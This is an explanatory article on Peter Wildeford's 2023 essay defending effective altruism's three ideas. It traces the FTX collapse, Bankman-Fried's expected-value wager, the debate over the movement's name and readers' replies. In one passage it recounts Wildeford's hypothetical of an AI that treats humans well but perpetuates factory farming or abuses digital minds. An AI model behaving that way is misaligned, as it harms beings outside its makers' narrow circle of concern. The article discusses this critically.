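# Peter Wildeford's "EA is three radical ideas I want to protect" (2023)

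## The movement, the three ideas and the FTX crisis before March 2023

*EA is three radical ideas I want to protect* is a short personal essay that Peter Wildeford, then co-chief executive of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 March 2023. Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and the movement around it. Wildeford wrote the essay after five bad months for the movement, when some members wanted to drop its name and recruit for particular causes instead. He replied that EA combines radical empathy, scope sensitivity and scout mindset, three ideas that seldom occur together elsewhere.

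Members of the movement use "cause area" for a broad problem that people work on or fund. The main ones are global health, farm animal welfare, and catastrophes that could end or cripple civilisation, above all from engineered pandemics and advanced AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs EA's main conferences and forum. Its undated web page *Core EA principles* describes how members choose among causes. They look for problems that affect a great many beings (importance), that few people already work on (neglectedness), and that they can see a way to make progress on (tractability).

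AI risk came in mostly on importance and neglectedness. A machine more capable than people and indifferent to them could end human history, and around 2010 hardly anyone studied the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been making that case in blog essays whose readers often went on to join EA, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took it to a wider public with his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. By 2017 the movement's largest funder had adopted the cause. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran that funder, explained in Open Philanthropy's *Radical Empathy* that it often ended up with unconventional targets such as farm animals and AI risk because other donors had neglected them. (Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.)

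### Radical empathy

Karnofsky wrote that essay to answer a different question: who deserves empathy and moral concern? He does not trust convention to answer it, because its record is so bad. Borrowing from Peter Singer's book *The Expanding Circle*, he cites a Greek tombstone of the fifth century BC that praises a man for killing seven enemies and, a few lines later, for having brought sorrow to no one. Plato improved on this by proposing that Greeks stop enslaving other Greeks, though he still allowed them to enslave non-Greeks. Karnofsky sees the same disregard for outsiders in modern American arguments about immigration, which focus much more on the wages of people already in the country than on the immigrants.

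So Karnofsky proposes to work hard at extending empathy "to everyone it should be extended to", even where that looks strange. He uses "radical" to mean the opposite of traditional, and says explicitly that it does not mean all-inclusive, because someone who gave moral weight to tables and chairs would have no basis for any decision. "Empathy" means recognising that another being has experiences worth considering, which does not require feeling what that being feels. He also rejects the idea that atrocities come mainly from cold abstraction, since ordinary people have often been cheerful about cruelty at close range, while Jeremy Bentham reasoned from a quantitative theory to the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women long before most people accepted either.

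The definition does not specify who should receive empathy. Karnofsky's historical examples show that convention has wrongly excluded whole populations, but they cannot show which of those excluded today deserve empathy, and he does not claim that they can. In 2017 he leaned against the view that chickens merit concern, and he did not consider insects or any algorithm then running on a computer strong candidates. He still wanted to put substantial money into farm animal welfare, because thoughtful people disagreed with him, his intuitions might be wrong, and the scale of mistreatment would be staggering if chickens do merit concern. He practised radical empathy as a way of acting under doubt about who matters, and his reasoning already relied on numbers.

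### Scope sensitivity and expected value

Being scope sensitive means judging how much an action matters by how many individuals it helps and how much it helps each of them. The standard evidence that people are not scope sensitive comes from a dispute over oil.

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected public authorities to claim damages for wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists put a price on such losses by contingent valuation, in which they describe a programme and ask people what they would pay for it. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to test the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) gave questionnaires to 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. The questionnaires described ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States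 where migrating waterfowl land and die, and asked what the respondent's household would pay to cover the ponds with nets. The three versions differed only in whether the nets would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths a year.

| Birds saved each year | Usable answers | Mean offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

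The average offer rose by eight dollars when the number of birds was a hundred times larger, a difference the team could not distinguish from chance. Similarly, in a companion survey on oil spills, when people could name any sum, they offered more for a programme against small spills than for one against both small and large spills.

Exxon paid for the work and stood to gain from a result that discredited the method, although one of the economists, Kevin Boyle, later wrote that the company did not help choose or run the studies. The team discarded 29 percent of the bird answers as protests, outliers, implausibly large sums or non-numbers, and reported that other ways of cleaning the data did not change the conclusion. With standard deviations between $132 and $187, each mean has a standard error of roughly $8 to $11, so the survey could have missed a real rise of $20 or $30, but hardly a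 doubling. The economist Richard Carson disputes the general lesson in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, arguing partly from opinion polls about public policy that such surveys are unlikely to be insensitive to scope as a rule. The results support a fairly narrow conclusion, that shoppers who had to price an unfamiliar good on the spot named a sum that barely depended on the quantity.

EA's claim is about what people ought to do, and it sets a stricter standard than the economists did. Desvousges and colleagues tested only whether people would offer any more money to save more birds. Nobody expected a household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds to pay $8,000 to save 200,000. But an altruist with a fixed budget has to choose between using it to save the smaller number and using it to save the larger. Yudkowsky retold the bird study in 2007 and soon afterwards summed up the moral as "shut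 up and multiply". Concern does not grow a hundredfold when the number of victims does, so he would have people follow the arithmetic when it conflicts with their feelings about scale.

The multiplication extends to uncertain outcomes through expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gives an example of expected value. One option has a 10 percent chance of saving 100 lives and otherwise saves nobody, while the other saves 5 lives for certain. The gamble saves 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 lives in expectation and the safe option saves 5, so the gamble is better even though it fails nine times in ten. CEA lists expected value among the principles it holds with somewhat less confidence. It warns that the principle is hard to apply when nobody supplies the exact probabilities,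 and nobody supplies them for AI risk.

### Scout mindset, and the lists before Wildeford's

The writer Julia Galef popularised the remaining term, first in a talk and then in her 2021 book *The Scout Mindset*. Scout mindset means wanting to see things as they are instead of defending what one already believes. Galef contrasts a scout, who needs an accurate map of the ground, with a soldier, who defends a position and treats contrary evidence as an attack. The mindset is useful to people trying to do the most good because someone attached to a favourite charity or cause is less likely to notice that another would do better.

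Wildeford did not claim to have discovered these ideas, and CEA had been publishing similar lists for years. Its 2017 guiding principles had five headings, and by 2022 its introduction to EA had four. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote the final text of that introduction.

| | Guiding principles (2017) | Introduction to EA (by 2022) | Core EA principles (undated) |
|---|---|---|---|
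| Whom to help | Commitment to others | Impartial altruism | Impartiality |
| How to choose | No heading of its own | Prioritization | Scope sensitivity; recognition of tradeoffs |
| How to think | Scientific mindset; openness | Open truthseeking | Scout mindset |
| How to behave | Integrity; collaborative spirit | Collaborative spirit | No heading of its own |

The right-hand column closely matches Wildeford's three ideas, but it is undated, so we can't tell from it who was following whom. The 2022 introduction shows that the content was familiar before he wrote. Most of what he means by radical empathy is impartiality, which gives no less weight to someone's interests because they are distant in space or time or belong to another species. He adds a deliberate search for anyone still left out of moral concern.

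Integrity had its own heading in 2017 but had since lost it. Wildeford puts honesty and integrity under scout mindset, but they only partly belong there, because a person can see the facts clearly and still lie to his customers.

### November 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. In the second week of November 2022, its customers rushed to withdraw their money. The exchange could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm spend customers' deposits, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

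Bankman-Fried was also the best-known effective altruist in business. When he was a student, William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, encouraged him to earn a great deal and give it away. In early 2022, his foundation opened the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on AI, pandemics and other long-term risks. In *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*, Beaty and Gamboa (2022) reported that his fortune of about $24 billion was almost entirely gone. The co-founder was Dustin Moskovitz, who funded Open Philanthropy, so the accusation came from someone very close to the centre of the movement.

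Its basis was expected value. In March 2022 Bankman-Fried had told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would accept a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world and a 49 percent chance of destroying it, and would keep accepting it. Each round has a positive expected return, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, but after ten rounds the chance that anything is left is about one in 840. Most effective altruists would refuse the bet, and CEA's page warns against reasoning that the ends justify the means. But the expected value formula alone contains no such warning, and someone who had learned only that could reach the same conclusion as Bankman-Fried.

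EA's institutions responded within days. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that the fund's staff had resigned over possible "deception or dishonesty" and that they expected many promised grants to go unpaid. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Statement on recent events* (2022), posted on 12 November, said that fraud had no place in the community and that EA "is not about a single individual". Karnofsky (2022), in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, wrote on 13 November that he now thought fraud very likely and was furious. At the end of the month, the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) to say that it had taken down its links to the Future Fund. It left some older discussions of Bankman-Fried in place for transparency.

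Wildeford had to respond to the crisis as co-leader, with Marcus Davis, of Rethink Priorities, which had counted on FTX's money. He had spent five years in industry as a data scientist and, by his own account, had been drawn to EA more than ten years before his essay. Rethink Priorities did research on several of the movement's causes, including animals and long-term risks. In *Rethink Priorities’ Leadership Statement on the FTX situation* on 23 November, Wildeford, Davis and colleagues condemned any fraud at FTX in the strongest terms. They planned no layoffs or pay cuts, but paused most hiring in three programmes and asked lawyers whether creditors could claw back past donations. They also disclosed that in August they had run an exercise to plan for losing FTX's funding. They had no inside knowledge, and chose the scenario because the funding was large and crypto businesses often fail.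 In hindsight, they thought they should have shared more of their risk assessments with other groups.

The statement drew an objection that bears on the third of Wildeford's ideas. Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone Infrastructure, complained in the comments that nobody yet knew enough about what had happened to condemn all of it "unequivocally", and that effective altruists would normally have challenged so sweeping a sentence. Others answered that he had misread the statement, which condemned fraud at FTX and made no claim about fraud in general, and that a public statement is no place for thought experiments about justified lies. Both sides were appealing to honesty, but Habryka meant stating one's beliefs precisely, while his critics cared more that frightened readers not mistake where Rethink Priorities stood.

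Wildeford had criticised the movement himself. On 1 September 2022 he posted *21 criticisms of EA I'm thinking about*, which he wrote in a hurry on the last day of a contest for critiques of EA and offered as starting points for conversation. Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad had disclosed in *Announcing a contest* that Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was funding it. FTX went bankrupt ten weeks after Wildeford's post. When he wrote the post and in March 2023, his job depended on the movement's donors, which gave him unusual knowledge of the movement and a stake in its survival.

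### The new year and the argument over the name

In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in the 1990s, and the apology angered many readers. The same month about ten members published a long joint critique of the movement. They had held most of their complaints since before FTX fell. On 3 February *Time* magazine published women's accounts of sexual harassment in EA circles, and later that month a trustee of CEA's parent charity resigned over one of these accounts.

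Discontent with the name was much older. Salon (2022), in a hostile article on the movement's marketing, recounts that early members chose "Effective Altruism" by vote around 2011 over alternatives such as "Effective Utilitarian Community" and "Big Visions Network". Jonas Vollmer (2021), in *Some quick notes on "Effective Altruism"*, recalls a careful process for naming CEA, but writes that the wider community then picked up the label without anyone quite deciding that it should.

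Vollmer, who ran the grantmaking body EA Funds, thought the name "effective altruism" sounded arrogant because it claimed moral credit and implied that other people were ineffective. City officials in Zurich had asked him, unprompted, why he considered them ineffective. He added that around half the participants at a 2019 gathering of EA leaders did not call themselves effective altruists, though they were happy to call themselves feminists or utilitarians. He admitted that the rest of his evidence was anecdotal, and he wanted proper surveys. The name did irritate some people outside the movement, though. *Defective Altruism* (2022), a socialist attack published in Current Affairs two months before FTX failed, opens by complaining that the name is self-righteous.

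Vollmer's suggestion of "global priorities" as a replacement got more attention than he intended. Ryan Carey was enthusiastic about it. A former CEA employee replied that he had considered the same name in 2015 and feared it would attract people seeking status and power. Another reader pointed out that students who hold a conference on global priorities don't sound modest either. When a later post, *Why I prefer effective altruism to global priorities*, portrayed Vollmer as leading a campaign to rename the movement, he objected strongly. His main recommendation had been to emphasize the name less and specific ideas and causes more.

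A better argument for that milder proposal emerged during 2022. If AI or an engineered virus might kill most people alive within a few decades, people don't need a theory about distant generations or unusual altruism to want to prevent it. Recruiters who began with EA's philosophy were asking newcomers to accept a contested premise that the conclusion did not require. Global health charities had little to gain from sharing a label with speculation about the far future, and after FTX the label was an obvious disadvantage.

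Habryka expressed the bluntest loss of confidence. In August 2021 Lightcone had opened an office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, and several hundred had used it. In March 2023 Lightcone published its reasons for closing the office. Habryka explained that his trust in the surrounding network of EA, AI safety and rationalist groups had been falling since before the FTX collapse, and that he no longer wanted to help the network grow. He was also wary of promoting AI safety instead of EA, because he suspected that worry about AI had helped bring the leading AI companies into being and that recruiting for AI safety might itself be doing harm. The office's last day was Friday 24 March, and Wildeford posted his essay the following Monday.

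## What the post argues, and whether the argument holds

Wildeford opens by saying that the essay is more an emotional piece recording his feelings and reservations than a logical one meant to persuade, and that he speaks for no institution. He understands why members question their commitment to EA, can see how promoting other brands might be a good move, and wants to do "whatever is most impactful". But he worries that people who move away from EA could lose the three ideas that attracted him to it.

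The post contains no survey data, which is reasonable for a personal essay of about a thousand words. Wildeford does give reasons, and they bear on practical decisions about which groups to fund and what to teach newcomers. He helped make such decisions himself. His forum profile lists him as a grant manager for the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build up the movement.

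### What Wildeford fears losing

Wildeford's version of radical empathy includes more beings than Karnofsky's did in 2017. He praises EA for extending concern to invertebrates and to potential digital minds (computer programs that might have experiences). He accepts special concern for family and friends, and asks for impartiality only in the decisions we make as altruists. He thinks those decisions should not depend even on whether a being thinks with neurons or on a chip.

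Wildeford fears that if people promoted only work on pandemic preparedness or AI risk, they might overlook entire classes of beings. His example is an AI that treats humans well but adopts common human views of other animals, and so keeps factory farming going or abuses vast numbers of digital minds. He calls this a subtle form of misalignment. Misalignment usually means that an AI's goals differ from those its makers intended, but the AI in his example does harm because it has learned ordinary human values. He believes that EA has produced many AI developers who avoid meat, and he doubts that any movement could have done so without combining work on factory farming with work on AI risk.

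This is the most distinctive argument in the essay, because it gives a reason for the same people to hold several of EA's concerns. A developer who cares only about human survival has no professional reason to think about chickens, and an animal advocate seldom has a say in how anyone trains an AI. Still, the developers' diets matter only if their values influence the systems they build. A vegetarian engineer at a company that trains its models to suit customers may change nothing. If she did work her views on meat into the product, many customers would object, and their objection would be partly fair. Wildeford discusses neither problem.

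Wildeford's idea of scope sensitivity includes "shut up and multiply", expected value reasoning and cause neutrality, which means choosing a cause by how much good one can do there, regardless of personal attachments. He wants people to help 100 individuals instead of 10 even when helping the 10 feels just as satisfying. He fears that people recruited to a single cause without learning this would choose the wrong risks to work on, or the wrong ways to tackle them. For example, someone working on pandemic preparedness might spend years on the disease in the news while neglecting a less familiar one that could kill far more people. A defender of single-cause recruiting could answer that EA has already compared the causes and newcomers only need to act on the result. That may be enough for choosing between malaria and AI, but it doesn't help a newcomer choose among dozens of AI projects, and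 it will mislead everyone if the ranking of causes changes.

Wildeford's account of scout mindset includes a willingness to be wrong about one's favourite way of helping. He adds that effective altruists hold each other to high standards of honesty, integrity and friendliness. He worries that without this mindset and these standards, single causes may attract people who argue counterproductively, reason badly and hold everyone else back. He says scout mindset is abundant in EA but gives no example.

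Wildeford had lived through crises in other movements. He belonged to New Atheism, the campaign against religion that grew up around the bestsellers of Richard Dawkins and others, when it split over Atheism Plus, a 2012 attempt to join atheism to feminism and other social causes. He was also in the animal rights movement when Wayne Pacelle, the head of the Humane Society of the United States, resigned over sexual harassment allegations, which he denied. Wildeford was troubled most by how badly the institutions handled such cases in that period. He concludes that crises are normal and that the response to them matters more. But his two examples had different outcomes. The big animal organisations carried on under their old names, while New Atheism largely broke up, and atheists went on being atheists without it. A movement can therefore break up without harming its central idea, which is roughly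 what people who wanted to drop the EA name hoped for.

Wildeford ends by saying he will stick with EA, "at least as an internal motivation", as long as he thinks it effectively represents the three ideas and no other movement does so better. Staying with it after that would be a failure of scout mindset. Someone could hold this position without ever using the words "effective altruism" in public.

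### The reasoning as premises

Without the autobiography, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Radical empathy, scope sensitivity and scout mindset are valuable. (A value judgement, which Wildeford asserts.)
2. They are rare outside EA, and the combination is rarer still. (Empirical. He relies on his own experience of people.)
3. EA spreads them together. (Empirical. His one piece of evidence is the AI developers who avoid meat.)
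4. People who promoted single causes without EA would not spread them. (Empirical, and a prediction. He words it as a worry.)
5. That loss would outweigh whatever single-cause promotion gains. (Partly empirical. He never states it.)
6. So EA is worth keeping, while it spreads the ideas and no other movement does so better.

The conclusion follows only with the unstated premise about gains and losses. Suppose an EA group would produce ten people who hold all three ideas, while an AI safety group at the same university would produce thirty capable researchers, five of whom hold all three. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe within a decade will want the thirty, but someone who thinks there is more time, or who shares Wildeford's worry about what a surviving AI would do to animals, may prefer the ten. Wildeford admits that other brands might have more impact, but he never estimates how much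 more, or how urgent the risks are. Much of his disagreement with the single-cause recruiters is probably about those two estimates.

Wildeford's evidence that the ideas are rare is that he rarely meets people with even one of them. After ten years in EA, he is not well placed to judge how everyone else thinks, and surveys can provide better evidence. It is also unclear whether EA spreads the ideas or attracts people who already have them. Wildeford credits the community with "cultivating" its members, but he also writes that the ideas drew him to it, so presumably they appealed to him beforehand. If EA mostly attracts such people, abandoning it would deprive them of a meeting place without making them much less common.

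Promoting single causes would preserve some of the ideas better than others. Scout mindset is the easiest to find elsewhere, since Galef wrote her book for general readers and Yudkowsky was teaching similar habits before EA had a name. An AI safety course could assign both writers. Scope sensitivity would partly survive too, because people who work on AI because it might kill everybody are already considering how many people are affected. But an AI safety course has little reason to ask whether its students should work on malaria instead, so cause neutrality would probably be lost. Radical empathy looks the most at risk, because people can work on pandemics or AI just to keep humans alive, without any view about the welfare of shrimp. This worry is no longer hypothetical. According to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a later forum essay, AI safety groups have often displaced EA groups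 on university campuses.

### Ideas, community and name

David Manheim, who had written about EA's different parts, commented on *EA is three radical ideas I want to protect* the day it appeared. He strongly agreed with it but feared that people protecting the ideas would accidentally bring in "a lot of baggage". He warned that members easily conflate the parts of EA, and said that anyone who endorses the movement should also say which parts they reject.

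Wildeford's reasons do not equally support defending the ideas, the community and the name. The ideas are in books and would outlast any organisation, and he is willing to give up the name. The large group of talented people who share the ideas is what he calls precious, so the essay mainly defends the community, on the ground that it keeps the ideas in circulation.

Wildeford therefore disagrees with the renamers less than his title suggests. A recruiter could address most of his worries without ever mentioning EA, by advertising an AI safety course in which students also read about factory farming and practise changing their minds. Keeping the EA name but teaching only AI risk would address none of them. His argument is about what newcomers learn, and it offers little support for the name itself, except that a shared label helps an animal researcher and an AI developer discover that they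 have something in common.

### The wager

FTX had damaged EA's name and strained its community. Whether it also counts against the ideas depends on how Bankman-Fried reasoned, and he professed something close to all three. In a January 2022 interview, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Cowen, 2022), he said he was vegan and accepted being described as a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce. He said managers too often forget to find out the truth about a problem before they start managing it. He also felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which led Cowen to propose the 51-to-49 bet, with a second Earth as the prize.

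Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths would not interact, since a duplicate adds less if humanity would eventually have settled the other planet anyway. He also wondered how anyone could know that those were the real odds. He then accepted the hypothetical's terms. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, he replied that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence."

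The arithmetic supports both men. If the world starts out worth 1, then after n rounds it is worth 2ⁿ with probability 0.51ⁿ and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is (2 × 0.51)ⁿ = 1.02ⁿ.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Value if so | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |

Someone who maximises expected value never reaches a round where stopping looks better, because each new round adds another 2 percent.

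If the bet were for money, diminishing returns would be an easy reason to refuse it, since a second million does less for most people than the first. Even charitable donors have reason for some caution. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* points out that businesses tend to fail together in a recession, so donors who all gambled on them might have to cut their giving at the same time. But for someone who is scope sensitive, lives don't lose value as their number grows. Refusing even the first round because of diminishing returns means valuing two Earths at less than 1/0.51, or about 1.96, times one Earth. If the people on the second Earth count as much as the people on the first, two Earths are worth exactly twice as much as one, so impartiality and scope sensitivity together remove the usual reason for caution.

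The better way to avoid the endless bet is to stop being risk-neutral and give losing everything more weight than it gets in an expected value calculation. A person who does this still prefers helping 100 people to helping 10, but no longer treats expected value as a complete rule for gambles. Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, similarly rejects the endless bet but wants to keep probabilities, calculated risks and big ambitions. Wildeford could easily agree, but he lists expected value reasoning among EA's strengths without saying when to stop using it.

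The wager came up again in court. Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm and pleaded guilty, testified against him in October 2023. As Weiss (2023) reported in *Caroline Ellison's latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*, she told the jury that he did not think rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted his utilitarianism. His views slowly influenced hers, and she said that when she joined the firm, she would not have believed she would one day send false balance sheets to lenders. At Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March 2024, his lawyer argued that he made decisions with math and without malice. Judge Lewis Kaplan agreed that he had relied on math but counted it against him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quoted Kaplan as saying that Bankman-Fried had been "betting on expected value" when he weighed the risk of getting caught against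 the chance of large gains. Cowen (2024) presented the judge's remarks alongside the interview in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, according to Neumeister (2026) in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*.

This does not prove that expected value reasoning caused the fraud. *Even in his final hour, Sam Bankman-Fried insisted FTX was a crisis* (Rowe, 2024) reports that Kaplan rejected the picture of Bankman-Fried as a misguided altruist and said he wanted enormous political influence. The appeals court found that he had spent customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments, and people have always stolen for such reasons without needing a philosophy to justify it. But if Ellison's account is right,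 Bankman-Fried took scope sensitivity very seriously and found no reason in it to refrain from fraud.

### Karnofsky's warning and the reply from honesty

Karnofsky (2022) had described the danger before FTX went bankrupt, in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, published on 2 September. He had long believed that critics should focus on the community because the core idea of doing the most good was solid, but he now thought the idea itself was dangerous if people took it too far. He argued that anyone who maximises one thing will sacrifice everything else to it, which is a terrible plan unless she is sure she has picked the right thing. Effective altruists are trying to maximise "good", but they can't define it or reliably measure it, and they disagree about what it is. Some think a future with more people is better and others think it is worse, so the two camps would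 be enemies if both maximised without restraint.

Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to honesty. It is debatable whether utilitarianism tells people to keep their promises, or to be candid when candour would cost a good charity some donations. If 80 percent of the utilitarians in EA concluded that it does and 20 percent that it doesn't, he thought, the community would be unusually dishonest, and might become more so, since honesty benefits people less when fewer of them practise it. He mostly agreed that fraud is bad for almost any goal, which would give a competent maximiser reason to avoid it. But he doubted that anyone could make that case convincingly enough to restrain everybody, and he pointed out that spreading a goal can be bad for the goal.

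That last point counts against Wildeford's wish for EA to keep spreading scope sensitivity. Wildeford also wants to keep the community so that it can protect the ideas, whereas Karnofsky thought EA had mostly stayed out of trouble because its members were reasonable people with mixed values, whose good sense protected the community from the ideas. After FTX collapsed, Karnofsky said he would now write that passage less reassuringly.

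Not everyone accepted Karnofsky's diagnosis. A commenter called Ardenlk replied that the strongest pressures on effective altruists already push them towards moderation, because they want people to like them, grew up with ordinary morality, and are afraid of looking weird. She suggested that doubt about what is good belongs among EA's core ideas, because it makes people hedge. In *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*, Manheim (2022) denied that EA requires maximising, but thought that much of the community had gone too far in that direction and done damage. In *Some thoughts on moderation in doing good*, published in May, Todd (2023) still called the choice between acting on one's own view, however extreme, and moderating it one of the deepest tensions in doing good.

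Wildeford can answer all this from his own text. Fraud violates the standards of honesty and integrity that he lists under scout mindset, and four months before the post he had joined his colleagues in condemning any fraud at FTX. The Centre for Effective Altruism had likewise said that EA "requires integrity" and that executives who lied to customers were not acting on its principles. On this view, Bankman-Fried is not a counterexample, because he lacked part of the third idea.

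The reply clears Wildeford of endorsing fraud, but it is less useful to someone deciding what to teach. Wildeford mentions honesty in one sentence, as a standard members already hold each other to, and does not say what a member should do when a lie looks likely to save more lives than the truth. A recruit who treats honesty as just one more good to weigh can always imagine stakes large enough to outweigh it. Radical empathy makes such stakes easier to find because it also counts the interests of animals, future people and perhaps digital minds. Honesty can rule out fraud only if it applies regardless of how much good a lie would do.

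Honesty would not make the wager acceptable either. Bankman-Fried could have explained the odds to everyone on Earth and then played ten rounds over their protests, and he would almost certainly have killed them all without deceiving anyone. Scope sensitivity therefore needs limits on both dishonest means and gambles that risk everything, and Wildeford states neither. The limit on gambles is harder to formulate, because every policy on AI or pandemics, including doing nothing, carries some risk of catastrophe, and a rule against all such risks would forbid every option.

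## How readers answered, and what surveys show about the post's claims

Forum readers liked *EA is three radical ideas I want to protect* very much. On 24 August 2026 it had 655 karma, the net total of readers' votes, with established users' votes counting for more. Joel McGuire called the score "stratospheric" in a comment just two days after publication. Only 12 people commented, leaving 16 comments in total, and none of them wanted EA to give up the three ideas. They argued mostly about what to call the ideas and how special they are.

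Several readers wanted to use the list to teach people about EA. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who taught undergraduate classes on EA, said he already hoped students would remember these three ideas if they forgot the details of public health, AI risk and factory farming. Elliot Davies expected to explain EA this way in future. Robert Praas agreed, because most people he met who had only heard of EA thought it meant earning more money to donate more.

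Holly Morgan, writing eight months after the post, liked CEA's list of four principles, which adds collaborative spirit. Wildeford mentions collaboration under scout mindset. There is a case for listing it separately, since people can be excellent judges of evidence and still treat their colleagues badly.

### Empathy or compassion

Bastian Jaeger, who first posted as bxjaeger, objected to the word "empathy" because people use it to mean feeling what another being feels, valuing that being's welfare, or both. He thought EA needed only the concern for welfare. People can care about a chicken that gets pecked to death on a factory farm without imagining being that chicken, which hardly anyone can do. He proposed "radical compassion" instead. Miller supported him by citing the psychologist Paul Bloom, who distinguishes emotional empathy from "rational compassion" and thinks compassion is the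 better guide to policy.

Michael St Jules replied that compassion usually means a response to existing suffering. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, is mostly about prevention. Some longtermists also want happy people to come into existence, which relieves nobody's suffering. St Jules would rather describe the aim as counting everyone who has interests and giving equal interests equal consideration. Jaeger conceded in June that compassion gives no reason to create future people, though it does give a reason to want them to have good lives. He was no longer arguing very strongly for "compassion", but he still argued that "empathy" was a particularly bad choice.

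Later research gives Wildeford some support. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 demographically similar members of the public. The effective altruists reported giving away an average of 15.6 percent of their income, compared with 10.5 percent for the organ donors and 3.7 percent for the members of the public. They also scored highest on "expansive altruism", a willingness to make sacrifices for others, even those who are far away or otherwise hard to feel for.

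But the effective altruists, unlike the organ donors, did not score higher than the controls on empathic concern, and they were worse than the controls at identifying emotions in written statements. Empathic concern is close to what Jaeger meant by compassion, so "compassion" describes what sets effective altruists apart no better than "empathy" does. St Jules's equal consideration of interests, which is more or less what CEA calls impartiality, fits these results best.

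Within all three groups, however, Law and colleagues found that more empathetic people scored higher on expansive altruism. When participants divided money between effective and ineffective charities, the more empathetic effective altruists and organ donors also gave more to the effective ones. Bloom's argument might lead one to expect empathy to hinder impartial giving instead. These are correlations, so they can't show that making people more empathetic would make them more impartial.

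McGuire objected to the terms used for the second idea. He wrote that "scope sensitivity" didn't stick in his mind because a newcomer can't tell from it what scope to be sensitive to, or from "shut up and multiply" what to multiply. He thought "cause neutral" was worse, because effective altruists should prefer the causes that do the most good, not be neutral about them. He suggested "follow the numbers" or "cost-effectiveness guided", and Siebe Rozendal suggested "Scale Matters". Wildeford was writing for people who knew the jargon, so this is hardly a fault in the essay, but it matters if teachers adopt his list.

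### Baggage, and signs of decline

Manheim's worry about "baggage" concerned substance as well as wording. In the longer posts his comment alluded to, he had argued that almost everyone accepts that people should do good and do it effectively, and that nearly all the real disagreement is over the word "impartial". Effective altruists agree that a person's nationality shouldn't matter, but they agree much less about whether future people count as much as living ones, and Manheim thought very few of them would give a chicken's happiness the same weight as a human's. He also counted expected value reasoning as a form of impartiality, between a certain benefit and a gamble on a larger one.

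Wildeford's essay is open to this criticism because he asks, in a single sentence, for impartiality across distance, time, species and what minds are physically made of. Someone who agrees about distance could easily accept the rest, although each needs its own argument. In his defence, he names all four openly, and a short personal essay is not the place to argue for each. But a teacher who uses his list should probably discuss them separately.

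Manheim also thought that members pick up views that aren't part of EA, such as a libertarian distrust of government, from the people around them, and that these views affect which causes they choose. If so, protecting the community as a whole will protect those views too. His remedy was to say openly which parts one rejects, though he admitted that this was socially much harder than agreeing.

A commenter called justsaying thought the community was already losing two of the three ideas. This person valued all three but had deactivated a real-name account and stopped taking part. In the commenter's view, many members now expected an AI catastrophe within decades, so they saw animal welfare as trivial and the far future as irrelevant. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's growing influence made this worse, because he doubts that any animals are sentient except perhaps chimpanzees. Quarrels over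 Bankman-Fried and sexual assault had also left people in no mood "to discuss malaria vaccines with curiosity".

The first half of this complaint partly confuses concern with priority. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone soon can care a great deal about chickens and still work on AI. But if members stop discussing animals for long enough, newcomers won't learn to care about them, which is the loss Wildeford feared from promoting single causes. Other members shared the complaint about AI. In a survey of 398 members around the start of 2024, 304 gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the community, and 16 percent of those 304 named too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism as a very important reason. This doesn't show whether members had become less concerned about animals or less open-minded.

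### How rare the ideas are

Ivan Madan felt warmth on reading the essay, but also "unsettling sadness" because it seemed to exclude the rest of humanity. He argued that the three traits are matters of degree, since everybody has some empathy and some sense of scale, and almost anyone can think like a scout in the right conditions. In his view, effective altruists are towards the high end, often because they have had the money, education or stability to get there. He thought recognising this would make them humbler.

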